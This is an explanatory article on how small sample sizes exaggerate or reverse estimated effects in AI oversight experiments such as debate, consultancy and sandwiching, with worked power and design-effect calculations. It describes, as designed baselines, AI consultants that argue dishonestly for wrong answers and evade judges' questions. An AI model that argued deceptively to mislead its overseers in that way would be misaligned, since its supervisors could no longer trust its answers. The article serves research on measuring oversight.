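# Exaggerated and wrong-signed effect estimates in small AI oversight experiments

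## Oversight experiments and the statistics used to report them

An AI oversight experiment measures how accurately a judge can evaluate the work of an AI system that knows more than the judge does, with and without a method meant to help. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Debate is the best-known method: two experts, often AI systems, argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Suppose researchers report that debate raised judge accuracy from 60% to 70%. This gain of ten percentage points is an estimate of the true gain, which is the difference they would see with an unlimited supply of similar questions and judges.

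*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 with 70.1% accuracy when aided by debate, compared with 60.0% when aided by a single AI adviser. How much to trust such a difference depends mostly on how many judged questions it is based on, and on whether the experiment would have become known if the difference had been smaller.

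The experiments address scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where they outperform their supervisors. Developers train current models partly on human ratings of their answers, and a rater who cannot tell a true answer from a plausible false one will reward plausibility. Remedies are hard to test when a model outperforms even experts, because nobody would have the correct answers to check the supervisors' verdicts against. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) adopted a method that Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which the model does better than the human judges but worse than experts. The judges work without help from the experts, who afterwards establish how often the judges were right. Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version in which an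 existing answer key replaced the experts.

Researchers create the gap in knowledge artificially. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes with a story of about 5,000 words. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let the debaters read a whole story but showed the judges only arguments and short quotations. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used specialised subjects: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language.

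An item is a question, answer or piece of AI work that a judge evaluates. An arm is one of the conditions that the researchers compare, such as debate or judging without help. The gain is the difference in judge accuracy between two arms, in percentage points. A rise from 60% to 70% is therefore a gain of ten points, although the relative increase is 17%.

### Protocols and baselines

An invented example shows how the arms differ. A judge must decide whether the tenant of a certain flat can leave after six months without paying a penalty. The judge has not read the forty-page lease and sees only the question and the two possible answers. Clause 4 lets tenants leave after six months, but clause 27 withdraws that right for furnished flats. The researchers know that this flat is furnished and that the correct answer is therefore no.

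In **unaided judging**, the judge answers from that information alone. Across many such leases, accuracy will be near 50% unless the judges know something about leases.

In **debate**, two experts who have read the lease argue for opposite answers. One quotes clause 4, and the other replies with clause 27 and the furniture. The judge decides after a fixed number of rounds or, in the version Michael and colleagues used, whenever the judge chooses to stop. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 in the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The expert arguing for "yes" cannot hide clause 27 from the judge, because the other expert can quote it.

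In **consultancy**, a single expert argues without an opponent for an answer the researchers assign, which is correct half the time. When the assigned answer is wrong, the consultant quotes clause 4 and evades the judge's questions about exceptions. Michael and colleagues designed this baseline as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a knowledgeable adviser is actively dishonest half the time. A judge who believed every consultant would score 50%.

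In **open consultancy**, a term from Fabien Roger (2024), the expert argues for the answer it would give itself. An AI consultant that has understood clause 27 argues for no, and one that missed it argues just as readily for yes. A judge can now do well by believing whatever the consultant says. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used a consultant that chose correctly on 88% of questions about a source text and 84% of text questions that had no source text. A judge who always deferred to it would have been right equally often.

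**Assisted judging** means judging with help from an AI system. The judge might question a chatbot with access to the lease, read its critique of a draft answer, or follow its advice on which clauses to look up. Bowman and colleagues tested plain chat. Recchia and colleagues tested chat with and without first showing participants two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. In a second study, they gave some participants AI guidance on how to check the AI's own claims online.

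Whether debate shows a gain can depend on the baseline. If judges assess 75% of leases correctly after a debate, debate beats a fully trusted assigned consultant by 25 points but loses by ten to a fully trusted open consultant that is right 85% of the time. Kenton and colleagues think consultancy is probably a weak baseline, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) say more bluntly that beating it only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They also object to the unaided baseline, because an unaided judge has less information.

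Their deeper complaint is that a judge who trusts a mostly honest model will be accurate without exercising any oversight. They would rather measure how much more a judge believes an AI arguing for the true answer than one arguing for the false answer, as a difference in log probability. If the judge gives the truthful AI a probability of 0.8 and the lying one 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The complaint is fair, but the earlier debate experiments they discuss compare judge accuracy, so random error in accuracy is what matters when reading those results.

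### Why the samples are small

Human verdicts are expensive. Recchia and colleagues paid each of their 192 participants £18.16 for four verdicts, or roughly £4.50 per verdict, and a typical session took about an hour, including the tutorial and some closing tests. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each of two tasks at a minimum of $20 an hour, and stopped at 100 questions per condition because they preferred careful work to volume. They then dropped one person from each task who did far better without help than the others, leaving four per task.

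Experiments with debates between people take even more work. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and spent nearly a year going from first pilots to final results. They collected 413 judged sessions across four arms, the smallest of which had 76.

More money only partly helps, because a judge who has heard one question about a story argued out knows too much to judge another question about the same story. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had only 200 questions left for all the human experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* after filtering for difficulty, clarity and repeated stories. They trained 30 judges, kept 21, and used over a thousand hours of judges' time. They collected 953 verdicts in their main test, but on only 47 different questions.

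Work by AI agents takes even longer to judge because each item is an episode, a record of the many steps a system took to write code or carry out some other task, rather than a single answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which covers three user studies, participants missed small but consequential errors when reading a long display of an agent's steps. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tracked people's gaze and physiological signals as they oversaw a programming agent, and its controlled experiment had 36 participants.

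Researchers can avoid most of this expense by using language models as judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analysed more than 75,000 verdicts from models and 507 from people. Collecting more verdicts does not add new items, though. The debates behind all of these verdicts drew on the same 100 pairs of statements. As the paper's title suggests, models also cannot simply stand in for people.

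### An invented study with 50 items per arm

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers have 100 leases, each with a question like the one above. They randomly assign 50 to consultancy and 50 to debate, with a different judge for every lease. The consultancy judges get 30 right (60%) and the debate judges get 35 right (70%), so the gain of ten percentage points is a difference of five correct verdicts.

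With another 100 leases, or a different set of judges, the count would have been different. The **standard error** is the typical size of this random error in the estimated gain. Here it is about 9.5 points, roughly as large as the gain itself. If the researchers repeated the study many times, about two thirds of the estimates would fall within 9.5 points of the true gain, and about 95% within 19 points.

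A **95% confidence interval** extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from −9 to +29 points. Intervals computed this way contain the true gain in about 95% of studies, provided the calculation's assumptions hold. Loosely, the interval is the range of values for the true gain that fit the data reasonably well. This one includes a large benefit, no benefit and a moderate harm.

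Published intervals can be nearly as wide. Carro and colleagues tested whether the benefit of a debate carries over to a related question that the debate did not address. Accuracy on the two kinds of question differed by only 0.8 points, which they took as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the interval for that difference ran from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so the data are also consistent with accuracy being 13 points lower on the related questions.

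The **p-value** is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if debate made no difference. For the ten-point gain it is about 0.29, so nearly three studies in ten would produce a gap of ten points or more even if debate had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. If the debate judges had got 40 leases right, the gain would have been 20 points, with a p-value of about 0.03 and an interval from 2.5 to 37.5 points.

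**Power** is the probability that a study will reach significance, given an assumed true effect. If debate adds ten points, the invented study has a power of about 18%. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which would take around 350 leases per arm.

A power calculation is only as reliable as the effect size it assumes. Carro and colleagues assumed a conventionally medium effect and calculated that they needed at least 200 participants, 20 in each of ten groups. Recchia and colleagues assumed a small effect and calculated that 192 participants would give 85% power for one comparison, between people with AI help and the AI alone. Neither calculation applies to smaller effects or to other comparisons in the same data.

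A p-value below 0.05 means that data this extreme would be unusual if the method did nothing. It does not mean that the method has a 95% chance of working, because that chance also depends on how often such methods work. Suppose, arbitrarily, that one candidate method in ten adds ten points and the rest do nothing, and that researchers run 1,000 studies of the invented size. About 18 of the 100 studies of working methods will reach significance, and so will about 45 of the 900 studies of useless ones, by chance and in either direction. About 45 of the 63 significant results would therefore be false alarms.

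A statistically significant gain may still be too small to matter, and the estimate may be far from the truth. A p-value above 0.05 does not show that a method failed. In a study of this size, a useful method would often produce the ten-point result above, but a useless method would produce it fairly often too.

All these figures also assume that the verdicts are independent. Michael and colleagues made this assumption but acknowledged that it was not strictly true, because they drew several questions from each story and held more than one debate on some questions. They therefore ran extra checks.

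With 50 items per arm, only an estimate of about 19 points or more reaches significance. If the true gain from debate is ten points, every significant estimate in debate's favour will therefore be nearly twice the true gain or more. The online chapter *Type S and M errors* explains that a low-powered study can produce a significant estimate only by exaggerating the effect.

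## How a significance threshold exaggerates effects and reverses signs

A study's true gain and standard error determine how large its significant estimates will be on average and how often they will have the wrong sign.

The exaggeration is easier to see when the true gain is less than ten points. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time with consultancy and 75% with debate, and researchers again assign 50 leases to each arm. On average, consultancy judges will get 35 leases right and debate judges 37.5.

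### Which estimates pass the threshold

The standard error comes first. In an arm with n items and a true accuracy of p, the observed accuracy typically misses p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two arms, the squares of these errors add up:

standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30/50 + 0.75 × 0.25/50) ≈ 0.089, or 8.9 points

This is slightly less than the 9.5 points of the earlier example, because observed accuracy varies less as true accuracy moves away from 50%.

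If the researchers repeated the study thousands of times with new leases and judges, the estimated gains would approximately follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centered on the true gain of five points. With 50 items per arm the approximation is close, though not exact, because correct verdicts come in whole numbers.

Dividing the true gain and the estimates by the standard error puts all studies on the same scale. The true gain becomes 5/8.9 = 0.56, the study's **signal-to-noise ratio**. The estimates scatter around 0.56 with a standard error of one, and an estimate is significant if it is more than 1.96 from zero in either direction. In percentage points, the threshold is 17.5, so a significant result requires about nine more correct verdicts in one arm than in the other, when the true difference is two and a half.

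An estimate reaches +17.5 points only if random error adds at least 12.5 points (1.40 standard errors) to the true gain, which happens in 8.1% of studies. It reaches −17.5 points only if random error subtracts at least 22.5 points (2.52 standard errors), which happens in 0.6%. Out of 1,000 studies, about 81 will be significantly in favour of debate, 6 significantly against it, and 913 not significant, so the power is about 9%.

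The 81 favourable significant estimates average 21.5 points. The 6 unfavourable ones, about 7% of the significant estimates, have the wrong sign and average −20.3 points. The average size of a significant estimate, ignoring sign, is 21.4 points, about 4.3 times the true gain. Even the smallest favourable one is 3.5 times the true gain.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines two measures of these errors. The **exaggeration ratio**, or **Type M error** (M for magnitude), is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. The **Type S error** (S for sign) is the probability that a significant estimate has the opposite sign to the true effect. Statisticians call the selection of significant results the **significance filter**, and the overestimation caused by selecting large estimates the **winner's curse**.

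Without selection, the lease study's estimate of a gain is unbiased. The 913 non-significant estimates average 3.7 points, and the average over all 1,000 studies is five points, the true gain. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, a 2026 overview of online experiments, also attributes the exaggeration to selection, because estimates with upward noise are over-represented among those above a threshold. Journals can select by preferring significant results. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) points out that authors or readers can also select by concentrating on significant results. Picking the largest of several estimates also produces a winner's curse, even without a threshold.

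The estimated gain is unbiased only if it keeps its sign. Someone who drops the minus signs, perhaps to ask how much the choice of protocol matters in either direction, will get an average of 8.2 points from the 1,000 studies, even with every result included. Van Zwet and Cator prove that dropping the signs always overestimates the size of an effect on average, and does so more when the effect is small or the standard error is large.

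Discarding the non-significant results in the lease study cuts the share of wrong-signed (negative) estimates from 29% to 7%. But the wrong-signed estimates that remain are more likely to mislead readers. Few people would draw a firm conclusion from a non-significant loss of three points, whereas a significant loss of 20 points looks like good evidence that debate misleads judges, when debate in fact helps them.

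### The formulas

The same steps work for any signal-to-noise ratio. Let r be that ratio, for a positive true effect. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation one falls below x, and let φ(x) be the height of its bell curve at x. Two probabilities do most of the work:

A = Φ(r − 1.96), the probability of a significant estimate with the right sign

B = Φ(−r − 1.96), the probability of a significant estimate with the wrong sign

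The three quantities are then:

power = A + B

Type S error = B / (A + B)

exaggeration ratio = (A − B) / (A + B) + [φ(1.96 − r) + φ(1.96 + r)] / [r × (A + B)]

Power is the probability of a significant result of either sign, and the Type S error rate is the share of significant results with the wrong sign. Calculating the exaggeration ratio also requires the average of all values above a point x in a standard normal distribution, which is φ(x)/(1 − Φ(x)).

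A right-signed estimate is significant when its random error exceeds 1.96 − r standard errors. These estimates average r + φ(1.96 − r)/A, which is the true effect plus their average error. A wrong-signed estimate is significant when its random error is large enough to cancel the true effect and pass the threshold on the other side. These estimates have an average size of φ(1.96 + r)/B − r. The average of the two values, weighted by A and B, is the average size of a significant estimate in standard errors. Dividing it by r gives the exaggeration ratio.

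Its first term is the contribution of the true effect, and is close to 1 when wrong signs are rare. The second term is the random error in the significant estimates, relative to the true effect. In the lease study, A is 0.0809 and B is 0.0059. The first term is 0.87 and the second is 3.42, for a total of about 4.3.

All three formulas depend only on r, so the number of items, the accuracy of the judges and the size of the gain matter only through their effect on r. An experiment with 200 items per arm and a true gain of 2.5 points has about the same power, exaggeration and risk of a wrong sign as one with 50 items per arm and a true gain of five points. Quadrupling the number of items halves the standard error, which makes up for halving the gain.

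Van Zwet and Cator proved that the exaggeration ratio always falls as r rises. Power rises with r, so lower power always means greater exaggeration. Gelman and Carlin had already shown this pattern by simulation. Lu, Qiu and Deng derived a closed formula for the exaggeration ratio in *A note on Type S/M errors in hypothesis testing*, and the software package *retrodesign* uses their formulas.

Simulation is a good way to check the algebra. A tutorial from the University of Virginia Library uses a hypothetical experiment on whether chewing gum improves test scores, with 100 students in each group. It assumes a true benefit of half a point and a standard error of 1.77 points, and draws 10,000 random estimates from the corresponding bell curve. About 6% of the estimates are significant. In absolute value, these average roughly eight times the true benefit, and about a fifth of them have the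 wrong sign.

### Sign errors fade before exaggeration does

The table applies the formulas to a range of true gains, keeping the standard error at 8.9 points.

| True gain (points) | Signal-to-noise ratio | Power | Type S error | Exaggeration ratio | Average size of a significant estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 5% | 39% | 23 | 21 |
| 2.2 | 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 9.4 | 21 |
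| 5.0 | 0.56 | 9% | 7% | 4.3 | 21 |
| 8.9 | 1.00 | 17% | 0.9% | 2.5 | 22 |
| 13.4 | 1.50 | 32% | 0.08% | 1.7 | 23 |
| 17.8 | 2.00 | 52% | 0.007% | 1.4 | 25 |
| 25.0 | 2.80 | 80% | 0.0001% | 1.1 | 28 |

At 17% power, fewer than one significant result in a hundred has the wrong sign, but the average significant estimate is two and a half times the true effect. Wrong signs quickly become rare as power rises, because they require a random error of more than 1.96 + r standard errors in the wrong direction, where r is the true effect divided by its standard error, and errors that large rapidly become less likely as r grows. Exaggeration persists as long as the threshold excludes a sizeable share of the estimates. Gelman and Carlin suggest worrying about exaggeration when power is below 50%, and about signs when it is below 10%.

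In the last column, the average significant estimate rises only from 21 points to 25 as the true gain rises from about one point to about 18. A significant gain of 21 points in a study of this size is therefore poor evidence of how large the true gain is, because the estimate mostly reflects where the significance threshold lies.

Selecting only significant results can also make confidence intervals less reliable. Across all 1,000 lease studies with a true gain of five points, about 95% of the 95% intervals contain that gain. Among the significant studies, only about 64% do, and every interval from a wrong-signed result misses it. Van Zwet and Cator prove that when power is 50% or less, intervals around significant estimates contain the true effect less often than their stated confidence level.

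A stricter threshold makes sign errors less common but increases exaggeration. If the researchers required p below 0.005 instead of 0.05, the share of significant results with the wrong sign would drop from 7% to 3%. But the smallest significant estimate would rise to 25 points, and the exaggeration ratio would rise from 4.3 to 5.6. Corrections for testing many hypotheses at once also increase exaggeration, because they make the threshold stricter.

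### Origins and early examples

The term Type S error comes from Gelman and Tuerlinckx (2000), in *Type S error rates*. They objected that significance tests control the rate of false alarms by assuming that the true difference is exactly zero, an assumption they thought made no sense in many applications. They considered a researcher who compares two quantities and either claims with confidence that one is larger or makes no claim. With conventional tests, up to 50% of the confident claims could have the wrong sign. The Type S formula approaches this limit as the signal-to-noise ratio approaches zero, because significant results become equally likely in both directions.

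Gelman and Carlin added the exaggeration ratio in 2014 and proposed what they called a **design calculation**, which uses a plausible true effect and the standard error to compute the power, Type S error and exaggeration ratio. They recommended doing this before a study and also afterward, especially when the result looks strong.

One of their examples was a 2013 psychology paper about voting preferences before the 2012 US presidential election. It reported a difference of 17 percentage points between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a p-value of 0.035. Gelman and Carlin calculated a standard error of 8.1 points from these figures, close to that of the lease study. Barack Obama's support had varied by only seven points over the whole campaign, so they took two points as the upper end of the plausible range for the difference.

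If the true difference was two points, the study had 6% power. A significant result had a 24% chance of having the wrong sign, and on average it exaggerated the true difference 9.7-fold. Gelman and Carlin got the 9.7 figure from a simulation, and the exact formula gives about 9.5. The figure is an average over all the significant results such a study could produce, so it does not prove that this particular estimate was 9.7 times too large.

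Their other main example had a much larger sample, but one still too small for the likely size of the effect. A 2007 analysis of 2,972 American parents reported that the most attractive parents were eight percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child, with a standard error of 3.3 points. But known influences on the sex ratio at birth, such as parental age and birth order, mostly shift it by less than two points, and Gelman and Carlin expected any effect of beauty to be well below one. If the true difference were one point, significant results would exaggerate it eightfold and have the wrong sign 19% of the time. If it were 0.1 points, the figures would be 77-fold and 46%.

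Low power is also common in medicine, even though researchers there usually plan sample sizes formally. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, analysed 23,747 randomised trials from the Cochrane database of medical reviews. They estimated a median power of 13%, at which a significant result exaggerates the true effect 2.9-fold on average. Most trials have 80% or 90% power to detect an effect that doctors would consider worthwhile, but many treatments have smaller effects, so Van Zwet and colleagues do not attribute the low power to poor planning.

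Psychology experiments of a common size give similar figures. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2019) describes an example in which researchers compare two groups of 33 people and the true difference is a fifth of a standard deviation. The power is again 13%, significant results exaggerate the difference about threefold, and 2% of them have the wrong sign.

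In AI research, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) applied the same calculations to experiments that compare the accuracy of two classifiers, models that sort items into categories. Both kinds of error grew as the test set got smaller, as the true difference in accuracy shrank, and as the two classifiers agreed on fewer items. An oversight experiment also compares two accuracies, so the same mechanism applies when the items are debates.

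### The dispute over Type S and Type M errors

The psychologist Daniel Lakens and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* that these quantities are less useful than their popularity suggests. Two of his co-authors, Enrico Toffalini and Gianmarco Altoè, had promoted the quantities before, including in the paper with the groups of 33. Lakens invited the two to join so that the criticism would be fair.

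Part of the argument is conceptual. Gelman and Tuerlinckx set aside the possibility that an effect is exactly zero. Lakens and colleagues reply that removing a single point from a continuous range changes no probabilities. If the true effect is barely above zero, 2.5% of studies will be significant in each direction, and half of the significant results will have the wrong sign. If the effect is exactly zero, the same 5% of studies will be significant. All of those results will be false alarms in a two-sided test, and half will be in the directional version that the authors prefer. In the blog post *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, Lakens (2025) calls the idea of Type S errors "conceptually incoherent".

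The paper recommends testing against the smallest effect that anyone cares about, rather than against zero. For example, researchers who would adopt debate only if it added at least five points would test whether the gain exceeds five. This is good advice for anyone planning a study, but it requires far more items than most oversight experiments have.

Lakens and colleagues also argue that low power stops mattering once a well-run test has reached significance, at least for the claim that an effect exists. The chance of a significant result in the wrong direction is never more than 2.5%, however small the study, and in the lease study it is only 0.6%. But the 0.6% is a share of all the studies, including the 913 that were not significant. Among the significant ones, 7% have the wrong sign, which is the relevant figure for a reader who hears only about those.

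Replication Index's *Gelman's Type-S Error* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that researchers who calculate power normally have a direction in mind, and that high power guards against wrong signs as well as missed effects. It concludes that nobody needs to go "beyond power" to control sign errors. The table supports this conclusion for a new study with enough items, but the argument is less useful to someone reading a small study that is already finished. Gelman answered that the post did not identify any errors in the work it criticized, and that people can reasonably prefer different methods.

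How much sign errors matter depends on the true effects in a field. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, a 2025 paper, estimated that a published medical result 2.22 standard errors from zero, only modestly past the threshold, has at least a 90.7% probability of having the correct sign. That estimate can't simply be applied to debate experiments, where the mix of true effects may be different.

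The objections to Type M error are more practical. The exaggeration ratio is an average, and some researchers have misused it to correct individual results. One team estimated that a programme reduced rearrests by 23.4 percentage points, then divided this by an exaggeration ratio of 1.2 and suggested a true reduction of 19.5 points. Lakens and colleagues simulated 100,000 experiments to show why this fails. Dividing by the ratio subtracts the most from the largest significant estimates, which may need less correction, and too little from those that barely passed the threshold.

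They recommend two alternatives. One is to report the **critical effect size**, the smallest estimate that could have been significant. For the lease study this is 17.5 points, so an estimated gain of five points could not have been significant. Researchers can calculate the critical effect size without guessing the true effect, but it does not indicate how large the exaggeration is likely to be.

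The other alternative, p-uniform, estimates the true effect by finding the one under which the observed significant results would be typical of significant results. In the simulation, it came much closer to the truth on average than dividing by the exaggeration ratio. But it is very unstable when applied to one study. A result with a p-value of 0.025 gives an estimate of about zero, and one with a p-value just under 0.05 gives a negative estimate. Lakens and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a large correction should be a reason to run an unbiased replication rather than a new estimate to believe.

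Their most serious objection is that, because nobody knows the true effect, a critic who dislikes a result can always assume a tiny one and announce a high risk of exaggeration. A design calculation would almost never prove the critic wrong. Gelman and Carlin's answer is to justify the assumed effect with outside evidence and to show results for a range of values, which limits the abuse without ruling it out. A claim such as "this gain is probably exaggerated fourfold" still depends on how good the reasons are for thinking that the true gain is about five points.

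In the blog post, Lakens also accused Gelman of changing position. The 2014 paper recommended design calculations before and after data collection, but Gelman had since described Type S and Type M errors as mainly a rhetorical tool that Gelman would not typically use. Gelman replied below the post, regretting the word "rhetorical" and saying it did not mean invalid or incoherent. The two errors describe what happens when people select results by significance. Gelman rarely does this and so rarely needs them, but still recommends them to researchers who do, and thinks some form of design analysis should come before almost every study.

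Both sides agree on the arithmetic and that selecting significant results from small studies inflates effects. Lakens and colleagues are right that sign errors become negligible even while power is still poor. In an oversight experiment with 50 items per arm, sign errors are a concern only if the true gain is around five points or less, but exaggeration is a concern over a much wider range of true gains.

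### Why the true effect must come from outside the study

Using a study's own estimate as the true effect, to avoid guessing, can make the study look more reliable than it is. Suppose the lease researchers observe a gain of 20 points when the true gain is five. With a gain of 20 points and a standard error of 8.9, the formulas give a power of 61%, an exaggeration ratio of 1.3, and almost no risk of a wrong sign. The correct figures, based on the true gain, are a power of 9%, an exaggeration ratio of 4.3, and a 7% risk of a wrong sign.

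This calculation would be reassuring for any significant result. A significant estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so treating it as the true effect always gives a power of at least 50% and an exaggeration ratio of at most 1.4. The more a study has exaggerated the effect, the higher its power will seem. Gelman and Carlin call this a vicious circle and use outside information to break it.

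Power computed from the observed effect adds no information beyond the p-value. Tanboga (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, notes that a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has an observed power of 50%, regardless of sample size. Statisticians have long advised against computing it for this reason. Gelman (2016), in *more on my paper with john carlin*, agrees and adds that researchers also use observed power to excuse disappointing results, by blaming low power for the lack of significance. A design calculation differs because it takes its assumed effect from other evidence.

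Evidence about the likely size of the true effect can come from systematic reviews, related experiments and knowledge of what limits the effect, such as the stability of voters' preferences. Published estimates need care because many of them were also selected for statistical significance. Researchers should not simply assume the smallest gain worth having, since the true gain may be smaller still. A ten-point improvement might be needed to justify the cost of debate, but that is no reason to think that debate delivers it. When the evidence is thin, Gelman and Carlin recommend trying a broad range of values. Shrinkage, which pulls past estimates towards small effects, follows the same logic.

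The mistake does more damage when researchers use an exaggerated estimate to plan the next experiment. Tanboga describes how this happens in drug trials, and it could also happen after the lease study. Suppose a second team trusts the average significant gain of 21.4 points and expects accuracy to rise from 70% to 91.4%. They will calculate that they need about 50 items per arm for 80% power. Their actual power will be 9%, the same as in the original study, and they will most likely report that debate failed to replicate. To have 80% power for the true gain of five points, they would need about 1,250 items per arm.

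## How much random error a study with tens of items carries

The formula behind the lease study's standard error applies to any gain, provided that every verdict is independent of the others. If the arms have n₁ and n₂ items and true accuracies of p₁ and p₂, then

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Suppose researchers test whether an AI-written critique helps people decide if a programming agent completed its task. Experts spend half a day on each of 60 long agent episodes to establish the correct verdict. Sixty judges then assess one episode each, 30 without the critique and 30 with it. If the true accuracies are 70% and 80%, the standard error of the estimated gain is √(0.70 × 0.30/30 + 0.80 × 0.20/30) ≈ 0.111, or 11.1 points. The typical random error is larger than the ten-point gain the researchers hope to measure.

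The table keeps those two accuracies and varies the number of items.

| Items per arm | Standard error (points) | Smallest significant gain (points) | Extra correct verdicts needed | Power for a ten-point gain | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.6 | 26.7 | 6 | 11% | 3.3 |
| 30 | 11.1 | 21.8 | 7 | 15% | 2.7 |
| 50 | 8.6 | 16.9 | 9 | 21% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 11.9 | 12 | 38% | 1.6 |
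| 200 | 4.3 | 8.4 | 17 | 64% | 1.2 |

The standard error of the difference in accuracy between arms depends less on the accuracies themselves than on the number of items. With 30 items per arm, it is 12.9 points if both accuracies are 50% and 7.7 points if both are 90%. A study of that size would have 80% power only if the critique raised accuracy from 70% to about 96%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this formula for comparing two AI models that answered different questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that its normal approximation fails in small samples. In their simulations of a single model's accuracy, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and did worse with fewer. The formula also gives an arm a standard error of zero if all 30 of its judges are right.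 Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which avoid this problem and are easy to compute.

For accuracies of 70% to 80%, the formula is accurate enough for planning a study, but p-values near the significance threshold depend on the choice of test. If 21 of 30 judges answer correctly without the critique and 28 of 30 with it, the usual normal approximation gives a p-value of about 0.02. Fisher's exact test, which Bowyer and colleagues consider too cautious in small samples, gives 0.04.

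### Why the number of verdicts is not the sample size

Sixty qualified judges are hard to find, so a more realistic study might have three judges per arm, each assessing ten episodes. Judges differ in skill and strictness, and one who approves almost everything will make the same mistake on most flawed episodes. Ten verdicts from that judge therefore contain less information than ten verdicts from ten people.

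The **intraclass correlation**, ρ, measures how much verdicts from the same group resemble each other, where a group might be all the verdicts of one judge. It is 0 if they are no more alike than verdicts from different groups, and 1 if they are always identical. With m verdicts in each group, the variance (the square of the standard error) increases by a factor called the **design effect**:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

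Suppose ρ is only 0.1. With ten verdicts per judge, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 30 verdicts in each arm are worth about 16 independent ones. The standard error rises from 11.1 to 15.3 points, and the smallest significant gain rises to 30 points. Judges who start at 70% could gain that much only by making no mistakes. With three judges per arm, or the four participants per task in the study by Bowman and colleagues, the data also give only a very rough estimate of ρ.

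Items can also fall into groups, such as questions about the same story or agent episodes involving the same codebase. Michael and colleagues analysed debates as if they were independent, even when several questions were about the same story. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error of a model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34.

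Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how shared templates affect random error by drawing many samples from existing test results. A model's score on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template. The standard deviation was 9.2 points when the 100 problems were ten variants each of ten templates, because a model that solves one variant usually solves the others (ρ was about 0.74). Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

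With ρ = 0.74 and m = 10, the design effect predicts a 2.8-fold increase in the standard deviation, but the measured increase was about 3.5-fold. Qiu traced the gap to the limited pool of templates. Samples that include much of a small pool vary less than samples from an unlimited one, which made the one-per-template scores look unusually stable. Correcting for this brought the prediction within a few percent of the measurement.

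Software tasks were much less alike than variants of a maths template. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the repository typically explained about 3% of the variance in an AI system's results. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Agent episodes on separate tasks are probably more like these software tasks than like the maths variants, but repeated attempts by one agent at one task could be nearly as redundant as variants of a template.

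Researchers commonly correct for grouping afterwards by resampling whole repositories to see how much the score changes, but this method fails when there are very few repositories. In Qiu's tests, its intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, because a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ. Qiu instead estimated ρ from the public results of ten earlier systems and widened the ordinary intervals accordingly, which brought their coverage on SWE-bench back to about 95%.

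### Many judges, few items

Once experts have graded an episode, adding judges is relatively cheap. Suppose five judges assess each episode, for 150 verdicts per arm. If the verdicts were independent, the standard error would be 5.0 points. But some episodes are hard for almost everyone, so verdicts on the same episode will be correlated. If that correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, the 150 verdicts carry as much information as about 68 independent ones, and the standard error is 7.4 points.

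Each additional judge helps less than the one before. With 30 episodes per arm and a correlation of 0.3, even unlimited judges would provide only as much information as 30/0.3 = 100 independent verdicts per arm. The standard error would never fall below 6.1 points, and power to detect a ten-point gain would never exceed 38%. Unlimited judges would show exactly how often people get the 30 episodes in each arm right, with the critique or without it. But the episodes in one arm may happen to be easier than those in the other, and only new episodes can average out that imbalance, because every new judge sees the same ones.

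The calculation assumes that each judge sees only one episode. In a **crossed design**, where many judges assess the same items, both kinds of grouping occur together. The variance of the gain then has three parts:

variance of the gain = judge part/J + item part/I + remainder/(I × J)

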